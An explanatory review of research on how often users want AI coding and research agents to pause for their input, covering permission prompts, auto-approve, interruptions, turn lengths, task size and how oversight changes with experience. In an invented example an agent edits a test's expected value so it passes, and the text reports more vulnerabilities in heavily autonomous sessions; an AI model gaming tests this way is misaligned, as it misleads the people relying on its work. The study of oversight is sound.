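# How often users want AI agents to check in: evidence from coding, browser and research agents

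## What is a check-in, and how can a preference for one be observed?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking in a browser. Software engineering made up nearly half of all agent actions in the sample behind Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and changes the project's files and runs programs on the developer's machine.

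A check-in is a point where the agent stops and waits for the user instead of carrying on. It takes the user's time and attention, but skipping it can be worse, because an agent that continues from a wrong assumption produces work that somebody later has to undo. How often users want check-ins is hard to establish because researchers can't observe preferences directly, only clicks, settings and answers to questionnaires.

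### How a session runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex agent works. The program around the model adds the user's message to a set of standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model then either requests a tool call, which is an action such as reading a file or running a command, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This loop can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. When the model writes a message to the user, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

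A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. The user's next message starts a new turn, in which the model also receives the earlier conversation. The turns in one conversation make up a session. The agent's last message in a turn may report finished work, but Bolin points out that it may also be a follow-up question. Anyone who counts turns without reading these last messages will mistake some questions for completed work.

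### One task, five stops

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop finds that a payment test fails because a basket that should cost 30.00 comes to 30.01. The developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant source files and reads them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this sequence for a request to fix failing tests.

The agent finds that the code rounds the tax on each item, while the shop's invoices round it once, on the total. It stops and asks which rule the company wants. Agents use clarifying questions like this one to get missing information or a choice between approaches. After getting the answer, the agent writes a plan to change the rounding function, adjust two files that depend on it and run the tests again. It then waits for plan approval, in which the user accepts, edits or rejects the plan before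 work begins. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, lists three possible answers: the user can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action in the user's place; approve it and review every edit by hand; or send the agent back to planning. The developer chooses to review by hand. Soon the agent needs to run a command that wipes and rebuilds the test database, so it uses a permission prompt to request approval for that one action. Under an auto-approve setting, the command would have run without a prompt.

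Apart from these three kinds of check-in, the user can also step in unasked. The developer sees the agent editing the expected price in the test instead of fixing the faulty rounding. The developer presses Escape, and Claude Code cancels the running tool call and waits. This is an interruption, a stop that the user forces while the agent is working. The developer repeats the instruction, and the agent finishes and reports that the payment test passes. An hour later, the developer discovers that refunds no longer work and writes back to complain. This is pushback, a correction, rejection or failure report that the user sends after a turn has ended.

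Some user messages fit neither definition, although they serve the purposes of both. In Claude Code, a user can type a correction while the agent is working. The agent reads it as soon as its current tool calls finish and adjusts within the same turn, so the correction arrives before the turn ends and doesn't stop the agent.

Three studies measure some of these stops, but their methods differ so much that each would record a different part of the payment task. Anthropic's study analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents.

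| Stop | Anthropic (logs) | Baumann and colleagues (logs) | Wu and colleagues (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question about rounding | Counted as a stop by the agent | Counted when the agent uses its question tool | Whether respondents want a pause when instructions are ambiguous |
| Plan approval | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |
| Permission prompt for the database command | Only through the share of sessions on full auto-approve | Not counted | How often respondents approve without close review |
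| Interruption with Escape | Counted | Counted | Reasons for intervening, but no count |
| Pushback about refunds | Not counted | Counted | Not separately |

The plan approval row is harder to classify than the others. In the *SWE-chat* data, the tool call that presents an agent's finished plan makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to execution. A developer who turned down the rounding plan could therefore be recorded as interrupting the agent, even though the agent had stopped to wait for an answer.

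Interruption rates also depend on how a study defines a turn. In *SWE-chat*, a turn runs from a user's prompt to the agent's response, so the three messages the developer typed in the payment task would count as three turns. Anthropic's study also ends a turn when the agent asks a question, which makes at least four. In Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers, a turn is a single pass through the cycle of model and tools, and the same task might take twenty. One press of the Escape key would therefore give an interruption rate of 33%, at most 25%, or 5%.

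Another problem with measuring pushback is that someone has to decide which messages count. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label messages as pushback or not, and its labels matched human ones in 79 of 100 test cases. Their definition also includes users who change their minds. A developer who writes "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as correcting the agent, even if the agent did exactly what the first message requested.

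### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for how much of the work the user does between stops, which a count of stops doesn't measure. The paper follows one request, for research on the use of generative AI in the United States, through five designs of the same agent. The model and tools stay fixed, and each design gives the user a different role.

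An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent supplies search terms, summaries or bits of code when asked. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent. In the example, the user edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* gives up that control. The agent plans and carries out the project and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge, while the user can comment, pause it or request changes. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it needs consent for an action or meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

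The consultant and approver roles are similar. In the example, the agent may ask a consultant what the final report should look like before writing it, whereas it shows an approver a format it has already picked and asks for a yes or no.

Since the agent is the same throughout, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as the designer's decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. So a developer who clicks through a permission prompt for each command is not an "approver" in their sense, although the word would fit in its everyday sense.

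The scale orders roles from most to least user involvement, not by how often the agent checks in. The user and agent communicate most often when the user is a collaborator. An operator's agent has less reason to stop because it does little on its own. A user who complains about constant questions may therefore want to hand over more of the task or do more of it themselves.

People can also switch roles within minutes. In the payment task, the developer is a consultant when answering the question about rounding, and would have become something like a collaborator by rewriting part of the plan before approving it. This may be one reason the roles work poorly as questionnaire options. Wu and colleagues tested the roles with pilot participants, who found them difficult and slow to interpret, and then replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

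### What logs, surveys and experiments can show

Logs record what large numbers of people did in their own projects. Claude Code, for instance, saves every message, tool use and result. Such logs don't show whether the user read a prompt before approving it or was glad to be asked.

Logs also cover only some users. *SWE-chat* includes only developers who installed a particular logging tool and work in public, and about 16% of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. It excludes sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did, including some where an earlier check-in might have helped most. Anthropic draws on a far larger population, but only of people who use its own models. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not inspect the data by hand, and they relied on Claude to classify it.

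A survey can record preferences that never show up in behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of the developers they surveyed wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and a developer can want this even if their agent never pauses. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports a survey of developers at Microsoft, who described in their own words where they did and did not want AI involved. The researchers then placed each answer on a five-level scale of autonomy themselves, so the result is an indirect measure of what developers would accept.

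Wu and colleagues suspect that habit and convenience may matter more when people grant an agent autonomy during actual work than when they accept it in principle. Respondents also misremember, and some may want to look careful. The wording of a question affects their answers too. In the same survey, ninety developers said what would make them grant an agent more autonomy and what one thing they would fix or add. Limits on the agent, including permissions and approval checkpoints, came up in 32% of answers to the first question and 12% of answers to the second. Part of that gap may exist because the second question allowed only one item, but a designer who read only the answers to that question would have thought that few people cared about limits.

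Survey responses may also be careless or written by AI. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They discarded 251 for implausibly short completion times. One of the rejected responses included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI model wrote it.

Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest steady. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

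Researchers could not answer the same question as cleanly from logs, because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary use and no one can arrange for every user to meet one. But the study is less realistic than ordinary use. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people may well read prompts differently when the database is theirs. The study also measures whether people catch a bad command, which bears on what protects them. It does not measure whether they would have wanted the prompt, and a user can sincerely prefer an arrangement that lets more mistakes through.

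### Why an untouched setting says little

Much of the log evidence concerns settings, above all whether users leave permission prompts switched on. A setting does not always reflect a user's choice. Some users do not know that the setting exists, and others work under a mode that their employer has fixed for the whole organisation. A developer who never opened the settings menu could have appeared to favour permission prompts in July 2026 and oppose them by September, only because Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in between.

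The setting may also affect how often the agent asks questions. According to Anthropic, auto mode removes routine permission prompts and nudges the agent to keep working without asking for clarification. The agent might therefore ask fewer questions because of the product's instructions, even if users want the same things and their requests are just as unclear. Codex likewise receives standing instructions on when to request permission for a command. Anthropic makes the general point that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

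A strict setting can also overstate how often a user wants check-ins. A developer can keep Claude Code in its manual mode but exempt trusted commands one by one, so that the session produces hardly any prompts.

Changing the default is better evidence of a preference than keeping it, because the user has acted. But it shows only that the user dislikes the prompts as the product delivers them. The developer with the payment test may be tired of approving every edit but still want the agent to ask which way the company rounds its tax.

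## Are users handing over longer tasks?

A user who lets an agent work for an hour before looking at the result has accepted a long gap between check-ins, whatever their settings. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that suggest users are handing over longer tasks. But the figures use three different measures, and only one is how long an agent works before it stops.

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to write tests for the whole checkout page, a job that would take a person six hours. The agent finishes in 25 minutes, and two other agents work on other parts of the shop throughout. The turn length is 25 minutes, the task length in human time is six hours, and a count of agent hours per day would record 75 minutes for the three agents together.

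Each of these numbers can change independently. A model that runs twice as fast halves the length of each turn, but the task would still take a person six hours. Starting another agent adds to the daily total, even though no single agent works any longer without the user.

### Most turns last less than a minute

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources. One was a sample of 998,481 tool calls, most of them probably from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't link these calls into sessions, so it couldn't use them to measure how long an agent ran. The turn lengths come from the other source, Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't list permission prompts among the events that end a turn, so the user may have approved commands during a long turn.

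The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. A developer who sends 50 messages each working day would see a turn longer than the 99.9th percentile about once a month.

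Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Its Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version of the same model, which could shorten a 45-second turn to 18 seconds even if the user delegated the same work. Agents that split work among helpers also finish sooner. More ambitious requests make turns longer, and the published figure combines these effects.

In the SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues found a median Claude Code turn of about 20 seconds. Nine turns in ten took less than a minute and a half, but the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. SWE-chat's definition of a turn should, if anything, make turns longer than the other study's, so it doesn't explain the shorter median. Faster models may be part of the reason, since these logs run to September 2026. The kind of work may also contribute, because users often asked the agent to explain existing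 code or to save and share changes, which can be quick.

A third series comes from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses companies' Claude Code data up to late April 2026 and reports a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so no turn can be recorded as shorter than that. The median is therefore compatible with the other two series.

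| Source | Users | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users, October 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 seconds | From under 25 minutes to over 45, then slightly lower |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who publish their logs, to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Company users, to late April 2026 | 1 minute, the lowest possible value | 94 minutes |

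The figures in the last column come from three different groups of users and measure time differently, so they don't show a rise from 25 to 94 minutes. Jellyfish counts idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, its researchers found one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. In another, the agent was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. These users did leave an agent alone for a long time, but it had few decisions to make and little to ask about.

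### New users can hide what old users do

A stable median does not show that individual users have stopped changing. Imagine 100 experienced users whose turns average 60 seconds. Over a few months they come to trust the agent with more, and their average rises to 90 seconds. Meanwhile, 200 newcomers join, with turns that average 30 seconds. If everyone takes the same number of turns, the pooled average is now

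(100 × 90 + 200 × 30) / 300 = 50 seconds.

The mean turn length has fallen from 60 to 50 seconds, even though every experienced user now lets the agent run 50% longer and no newcomer has shortened their turns. If each user's turns are all the same length, the median falls further, from 60 to 30 seconds.

Newcomers who never let an agent run for long also lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. If they double the total number of turns, the longest 0.1% of all turns are the longest 0.2% of experienced users' turns. The 99.9th percentile then falls to what used to be the 99.8th, even if experienced users change nothing.

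Claude Code's longest turns became shorter between January and mid-February 2026, and an influx of new users may have contributed. Anthropic reports that the user base doubled in that period. The company also suspects that people had spent the holidays on hobby projects and then returned to more narrowly defined tasks at work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted the same dip in Anthropic's chart, followed by a rebound when the company released its Opus 4.6 model.

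Anthropic argues that an influx of inexperienced users, who give the agent less latitude, would keep the median turn length flat. That is plausible, and it fits the company's data showing that experienced users choose auto-approve more often. But the median would also stay flat if nobody had changed their behavior. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need turn lengths for the same people over time, and Anthropic's main chart pools all interactive use.

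### Users ask Codex for bigger jobs

OpenAI has data on the size of the tasks themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers three groups of Codex users. Individual users have personal accounts, free or paid. Organisational users have business or enterprise plans. The third group is OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits and know the models unusually well.

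The task-size figures cover only a 0.1% random sample of individual users who let OpenAI train models on their data. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, read their conversations and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do what the user asked without AI. It was told to exclude waiting, approvals and the agent's running time.

In December 2025, 2.1% of the sampled users active that month made at least one request that the model estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who made at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period. The data for February and March are incomplete, which affects the path of the increase more than its size.

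The estimates are rough, and OpenAI's companion post, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the same model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. So the model can tell small problems from large ones, at least among self-contained puzzles, but this doesn't establish that it can recognise eight hours of work in a messy software project.

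Heavier use alone can also raise the result, because the measure counts only each user's largest request of the month. Suppose one request in a hundred is worth eight hours, and that share stays constant. A user who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that large, and a user who makes 50 has about a 39% chance. If every user went from 10 requests to 50, the share of users over the threshold would roughly quadruple, even though the typical request was no bigger. More requests also mean more chances for the model to overestimate one and put the user over the threshold.

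The mix of users also changed. Weekly active Codex users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and the number of non-developers grew fastest. Newcomers don't necessarily lower this measure the way they lower turn length in the invented example. Someone who has never programmed can ask for a complete app in one sentence, and the model may well estimate that request at more than eight hours. The estimate is also based on what the user asked for, whether or not Codex completed it.

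The increase from 2.1% to 25.6% is large enough that some of it probably reflects users handing over longer tasks, but heavier use and new users could account for a good part of it. The published figures don't separate these effects.

Johnston and colleagues also found that, in May 2026, the first turn of a Codex thread, or conversation, was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour. They infer that users hand over the broadest part of the job first and then send narrower refinements.

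Tasks could grow while the median turn stays short. A user might hand over a day's work in one message and then send six small corrections. Six of the seven turns would be brief, so the median would be too, and a study that looked only at the median would miss the large handover. A long first turn also doesn't necessarily mean the user wants to be left alone. They may plan to check the result closely and steer from there.

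### Agent hours add up across agents

Johnston and colleagues measured daily runtime by adding up the length of all the turns a user started on a given day. On 11 June 2026, the median among OpenAI employees who used Codex that day was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees' daily runtime had recently been about 71 hours, nearly 88% more than in early April. That is equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock, or more agents working for part of the day. The total doesn't measure how long any one agent worked without stopping.

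Totals were much lower outside OpenAI, where the median user ran Codex only occasionally during the day. But the heaviest users increased their use over the study period, with the 99th percentile rising by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individual users.

These totals can include time spent waiting for the user. The researchers removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, many of which occur while an agent waits for an answer, but kept shorter ones. If a user takes 25 minutes to answer a question, that could add 25 minutes to the agent's measured runtime. A user who has the agent check in often and replies slowly would then seem to be delegating more.

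*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents, which people direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic employees. Like the Codex totals, this ratio does not measure how long each agent ran between stops. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, with data to June 2026, Codex rather than ChatGPT accounted for 64% of the text that models produced for business customers. That is a sign of how much work goes to agents, but a large amount of text could come from one long task or from hundreds of short ones.

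### Could agents handle more than users let them?

Anthropic concluded from its study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, users could drop some of their check-ins and let agents run longer without getting worse results.

Part of the evidence is a comparison with estimates from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic itself warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how long a person would take to do the task, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. If an agent does five hours of human work in 40 minutes, the figures will differ widely even when the user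 has delegated as much as the agent can handle. The same problem affects Baumann and colleagues' comparison of their 55-minute turn with a later METR estimate of 12 hours.

The Codex estimates are easier to compare with METR's because both measure how long a task would take a person. They suggest a smaller gap. By May 2026, about a quarter of the sampled users were making at least one request a month that the model estimated would take a person eight hours or more. The models are different and the measure is much cruder, but the estimates show that large handovers are not confined to one turn in a thousand.

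A 50% success rate is also low enough that anyone who hands over a five-hour task must check whether the agent succeeded. METR's tests involve no interaction with a user and no real consequences. A developer who needs the agent to succeed nine times in ten would need to hand over easier tasks or check on the hard ones along the way. For that developer, the gap between METR's figure and actual use may reflect sensible caution.

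Most people don't have a five-hour task to give. A turn may be short because the request is small, as when a user asks what a function does and the agent answers in ten seconds. A case counts towards an overhang only if the user broke up or supervised work that the agent could have done alone, and turn lengths don't show which cases those are.

Anthropic also notes that the longest turns grew smoothly from October to January, without a jump with each new model. It infers that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements contributed too. It claims only that better models were not the whole cause, which seems fair. But the chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which would smooth out any sudden jump, and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

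Later data look less smooth. In Jellyfish Research's series, the longest turns with Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90. Jellyfish thinks users were exploring the new model and learning how far they could trust it. If so, it is hard to separate the effect of a new model from users' willingness to delegate, because the new model itself changes that willingness.

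Anthropic's own staff provide more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This at least shows that less intervention didn't prevent success.

But the same pattern would appear if the agent had made fewer mistakes, because users would have had less to correct even if they were no more willing to leave it alone. There is an overhang only if some of the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary, and we can't tell from the averages how many were. The measures have problems too. Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while Anthropic reports interventions as an average per session, which could also fall if sessions got shorter. The figures also come from Anthropic's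 own employees, who know Claude Code better than most users do.

Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns, those above the 99.9th percentile, produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th. It concluded that long-running agents are more productive. But these turns lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with a median of one minute, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute. Users also choose which jobs to leave running, and they may choose the ones that suit an agent.

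Baumann and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, suggesting that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent both wrote code. This doesn't prove that autonomy caused the vulnerabilities, because people may delegate different kinds of projects. The group of developers also changed, as the data grew from 205 repositories in April to 707 in September. Still, the higher rate is a reason to doubt that users could hand over more without drawbacks.

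Under both readings, how much autonomy users give an agent depends on how far they trust it. It may depend just as much on how much time they have. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Some of those agents have presumably asked a question, while others may have finished their task and be waiting for the next one. Removing check-ins would not give the finished agents anything to do, because they are waiting for busy users to assign more work.

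The idle time may not be a loss, either. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that Anthropic's report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an agent waits an hour for an answer while its user works on something more important, the user loses little.

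## How does supervision change as people get used to an agent?

More experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without permission prompts more often, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

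Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom have to stop one under way. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when to do so. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require people to approve every action, which it expects to add friction without necessarily making agents safer. That advice depends on experienced users watching the agent when they stop approving each action.

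The rise in interruptions is small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. At that length, a new user interrupts about once every five sessions and an experienced one about once every three.

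### Equally careful users can interrupt at different rates

Two equally vigilant developers can have different interruption rates because they approve actions differently. Suppose each gives an agent 100 turns of work and notices all 10 turns that go wrong. One reviews each action before it runs, refuses 8 of the bad actions at the permission prompt and interrupts the agent twice, for an interruption rate of 2%. The other uses auto-approve, never sees a prompt and interrupts all 10 times, for a rate of 10%.

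They aren't equally safe, though. A refused command never runs, whereas an interruption may come after the agent has already deleted the file.

If refused prompts counted as interruptions, both developers would have a rate of 10%. Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether they count, but its explanation implies that they don't. If they did count, approving by hand wouldn't lower a new user's rate, and the rise from 5% to 9% would mean that experienced users really do object more often.

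A higher interruption rate doesn't prove that users are as vigilant as before, either. If the developer on auto-approve noticed only 6 of the 10 bad turns, their interruption rate would still be three times the other developer's, even though four mistakes would have gone through.

The example also gives a rough idea of how much of the rise could come from the switch to auto-approve. Suppose every user behaves like one of these two developers, and all sessions have the same number of turns. With 20% of sessions on auto-approve, the overall interruption rate is

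0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

With 40% on auto-approve, the interruption rate is 5.2%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points, while Anthropic found an increase of about 4. For the switch to auto-approve alone to raise the rate from 5% to 9%, users who approve by hand would have to interrupt 1% of turns and users on auto-approve 21%. If both groups were equally vigilant, those who approve by hand would also be refusing an action in about 20% of turns. But users refuse only about 3% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Those who approve by hand would therefore need to see seven or eight prompts in every turn, which seems like a lot when the median turn lasts 45 seconds.

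This calculation may understate how much the switch matters, because by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some or all shell commands without asking. But something else probably changes with experience as well.

### Who reaches 750 sessions?

The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. So the most experienced users in the data are very heavy users who had used the agent for five months at most.

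These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. For example, a tool might have 100 new users, of whom 20 use auto-approve from the first day and 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the tool, 20 of the remaining 50 use auto-approve. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed how they work.

Auto-approve may also be part of the reason some people get through 750 sessions so quickly, because a developer who doesn't have to answer prompts can run several agents at once.

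Departures could explain the whole rise only if they were as lopsided as in the example, and Anthropic's study gives no figures for people who stopped using Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding* report, users whom Claude rated as novices at the task gave up on 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. This is only a hint about who leaves, because a novice at the task may have used the agent for months, and someone who gives up on a session may keep using the product.

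People differ enough that a change in who is using the agent could matter. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%.

### Finding the setting, or tiring of the prompts

Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so some users may have wanted auto-approve all along and only later learned how to turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences, but it takes the gradual slope as a sign that trust builds steadily. The slope is weak evidence for that. Even if each person switched for good on the day they discovered the setting, the average would rise gradually because people would discover it on different days. Anthropic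 also smoothed the curve, which can make changes look more gradual.

Fatigue could produce the same pattern, because an engineer who is tired of prompts may turn them off without trusting the agent any more than before. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

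The announced change also makes it possible to test these explanations. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, so people who have joined since then didn't have to find a setting to avoid routine prompts. If they still interrupt more as they gain experience, a shift from approving actions to watching can't be the main cause, because most of them never approved actions by hand.

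### Harder tasks could raise both curves

Anthropic notes in a footnote that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Harder tasks could also explain why these users auto-approve more. Approving each step of a long task becomes impractical, and there are more steps at which something can go wrong. A developer who moves from fixing a typo to rebuilding a checkout page might turn off the prompts and interrupt more often, even if their trust in the agent hasn't changed.

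Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers fit this explanation. Claude judged that a human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests the complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, but it can't measure experience in these data.

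The work people gave Claude Code changed around that time. The *Agentic coding* report found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. The sample has fewer than two sessions per person, so it can't show whether any given user's tasks got harder. But a user's 750th session always happens at a later date than their tenth, so anything that changed for everyone that winter can look like an effect of experience.

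The agents changed as well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, credit it with making coding agents more reliable. They compared what four early adopters wrote in 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026, and found that agents had become much more involved in the work. The early adopters were prominent engineers, so they aren't a fair baseline for a broader group, and Ververs and colleagues claim no statistical generalisation. Still, if developers in general were handing over more work by early 2026, people with 750 sessions would have been doing so too, regardless of what they had learned from earlier sessions.

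### What following the same people would add

Anthropic's charts group usage by session count, and its description doesn't say that they include only people who appear at both ends of the curve. If a study compared each user's tenth session with the same user's 500th, the rise could not come from people quitting or from lasting differences between early and late adopters. It could still come from better models or harder tasks. To rule those out, researchers could compare, within a single week, people who started months apart and are using the same model for the same kind of task.

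*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, but in code review rather than live sessions. It used data from GitHub, a site where developers share code and review proposed changes, called pull requests, before accepting them. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents, and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, and 28% became less so.

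Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In models fitted to each reviewer, approval rose with the number of past reviews for 65% of reviewers and with the calendar date for 46%. They conclude that experience drives the trend. But a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

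The reviewers also commented less. They left an average of 1.01 comments on specific lines of code per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. This fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which experienced users supervise agents differently but no less attentively. However, someone reviewing finished code has no running agent to interrupt, so the study can't show whether people who approve more readily also watch more closely while an agent works.

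Interventions per session fell among Anthropic's own staff, which is the closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison for live sessions. If those employees were gaining experience, the fall runs opposite to the interruption curve, which rises with experience. However, the curve counts interruptions per turn rather than per session, and better models may explain the fall.

Longer studies of supervision are hard to do from outside the AI companies. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed developers on tasks chosen to fit into 40 minutes and left longer observation to future work. Anthropic has let three outside research groups study Claude usage, but each study drew its own random sample. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the programme didn't support following users over time as of August 2026.

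### Experienced chat users delegate less

Anthropic's *Economic Index report: Learning curves* (2026) compares newer and longer-term users of Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to give an instruction and take the result, and more likely to work back and forth with Claude. The Business Engineer, a business analysis site, puts the first difference at 8.7 percentage points and the second at 3.6.

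This agrees with the interruption curve, because experienced users of both products redirect the AI more. It seems to contradict the auto-approve curve, but chat users who refine a draft over several messages are shaping the result, while Claude Code users who turn off approval prompts have only stopped approving the steps. The chat data may also be missing some of the users most willing to delegate, since coding work has been moving from Claude.ai to tools such as Claude Code.

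Claude rated longer-term users' conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often than newer users'. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and 4 points when it also accounted for the model, type of use and country. The Claude Code curves would be more informative with similar controls. Even with these controls, though, early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, or people with poor results may have left. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

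Survey evidence has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, in which those with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. Developers with more tolerance for risk also accepted more autonomy, and they may well be the ones who try new tools early, so risk tolerance could explain some of the link between experience and autonomy.

### What takes the place of approval?

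In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to more often approve the remaining permission prompts without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. The comparison doesn't cover how closely they watched the agent, so they could still have compensated by watching it more, as Anthropic describes.

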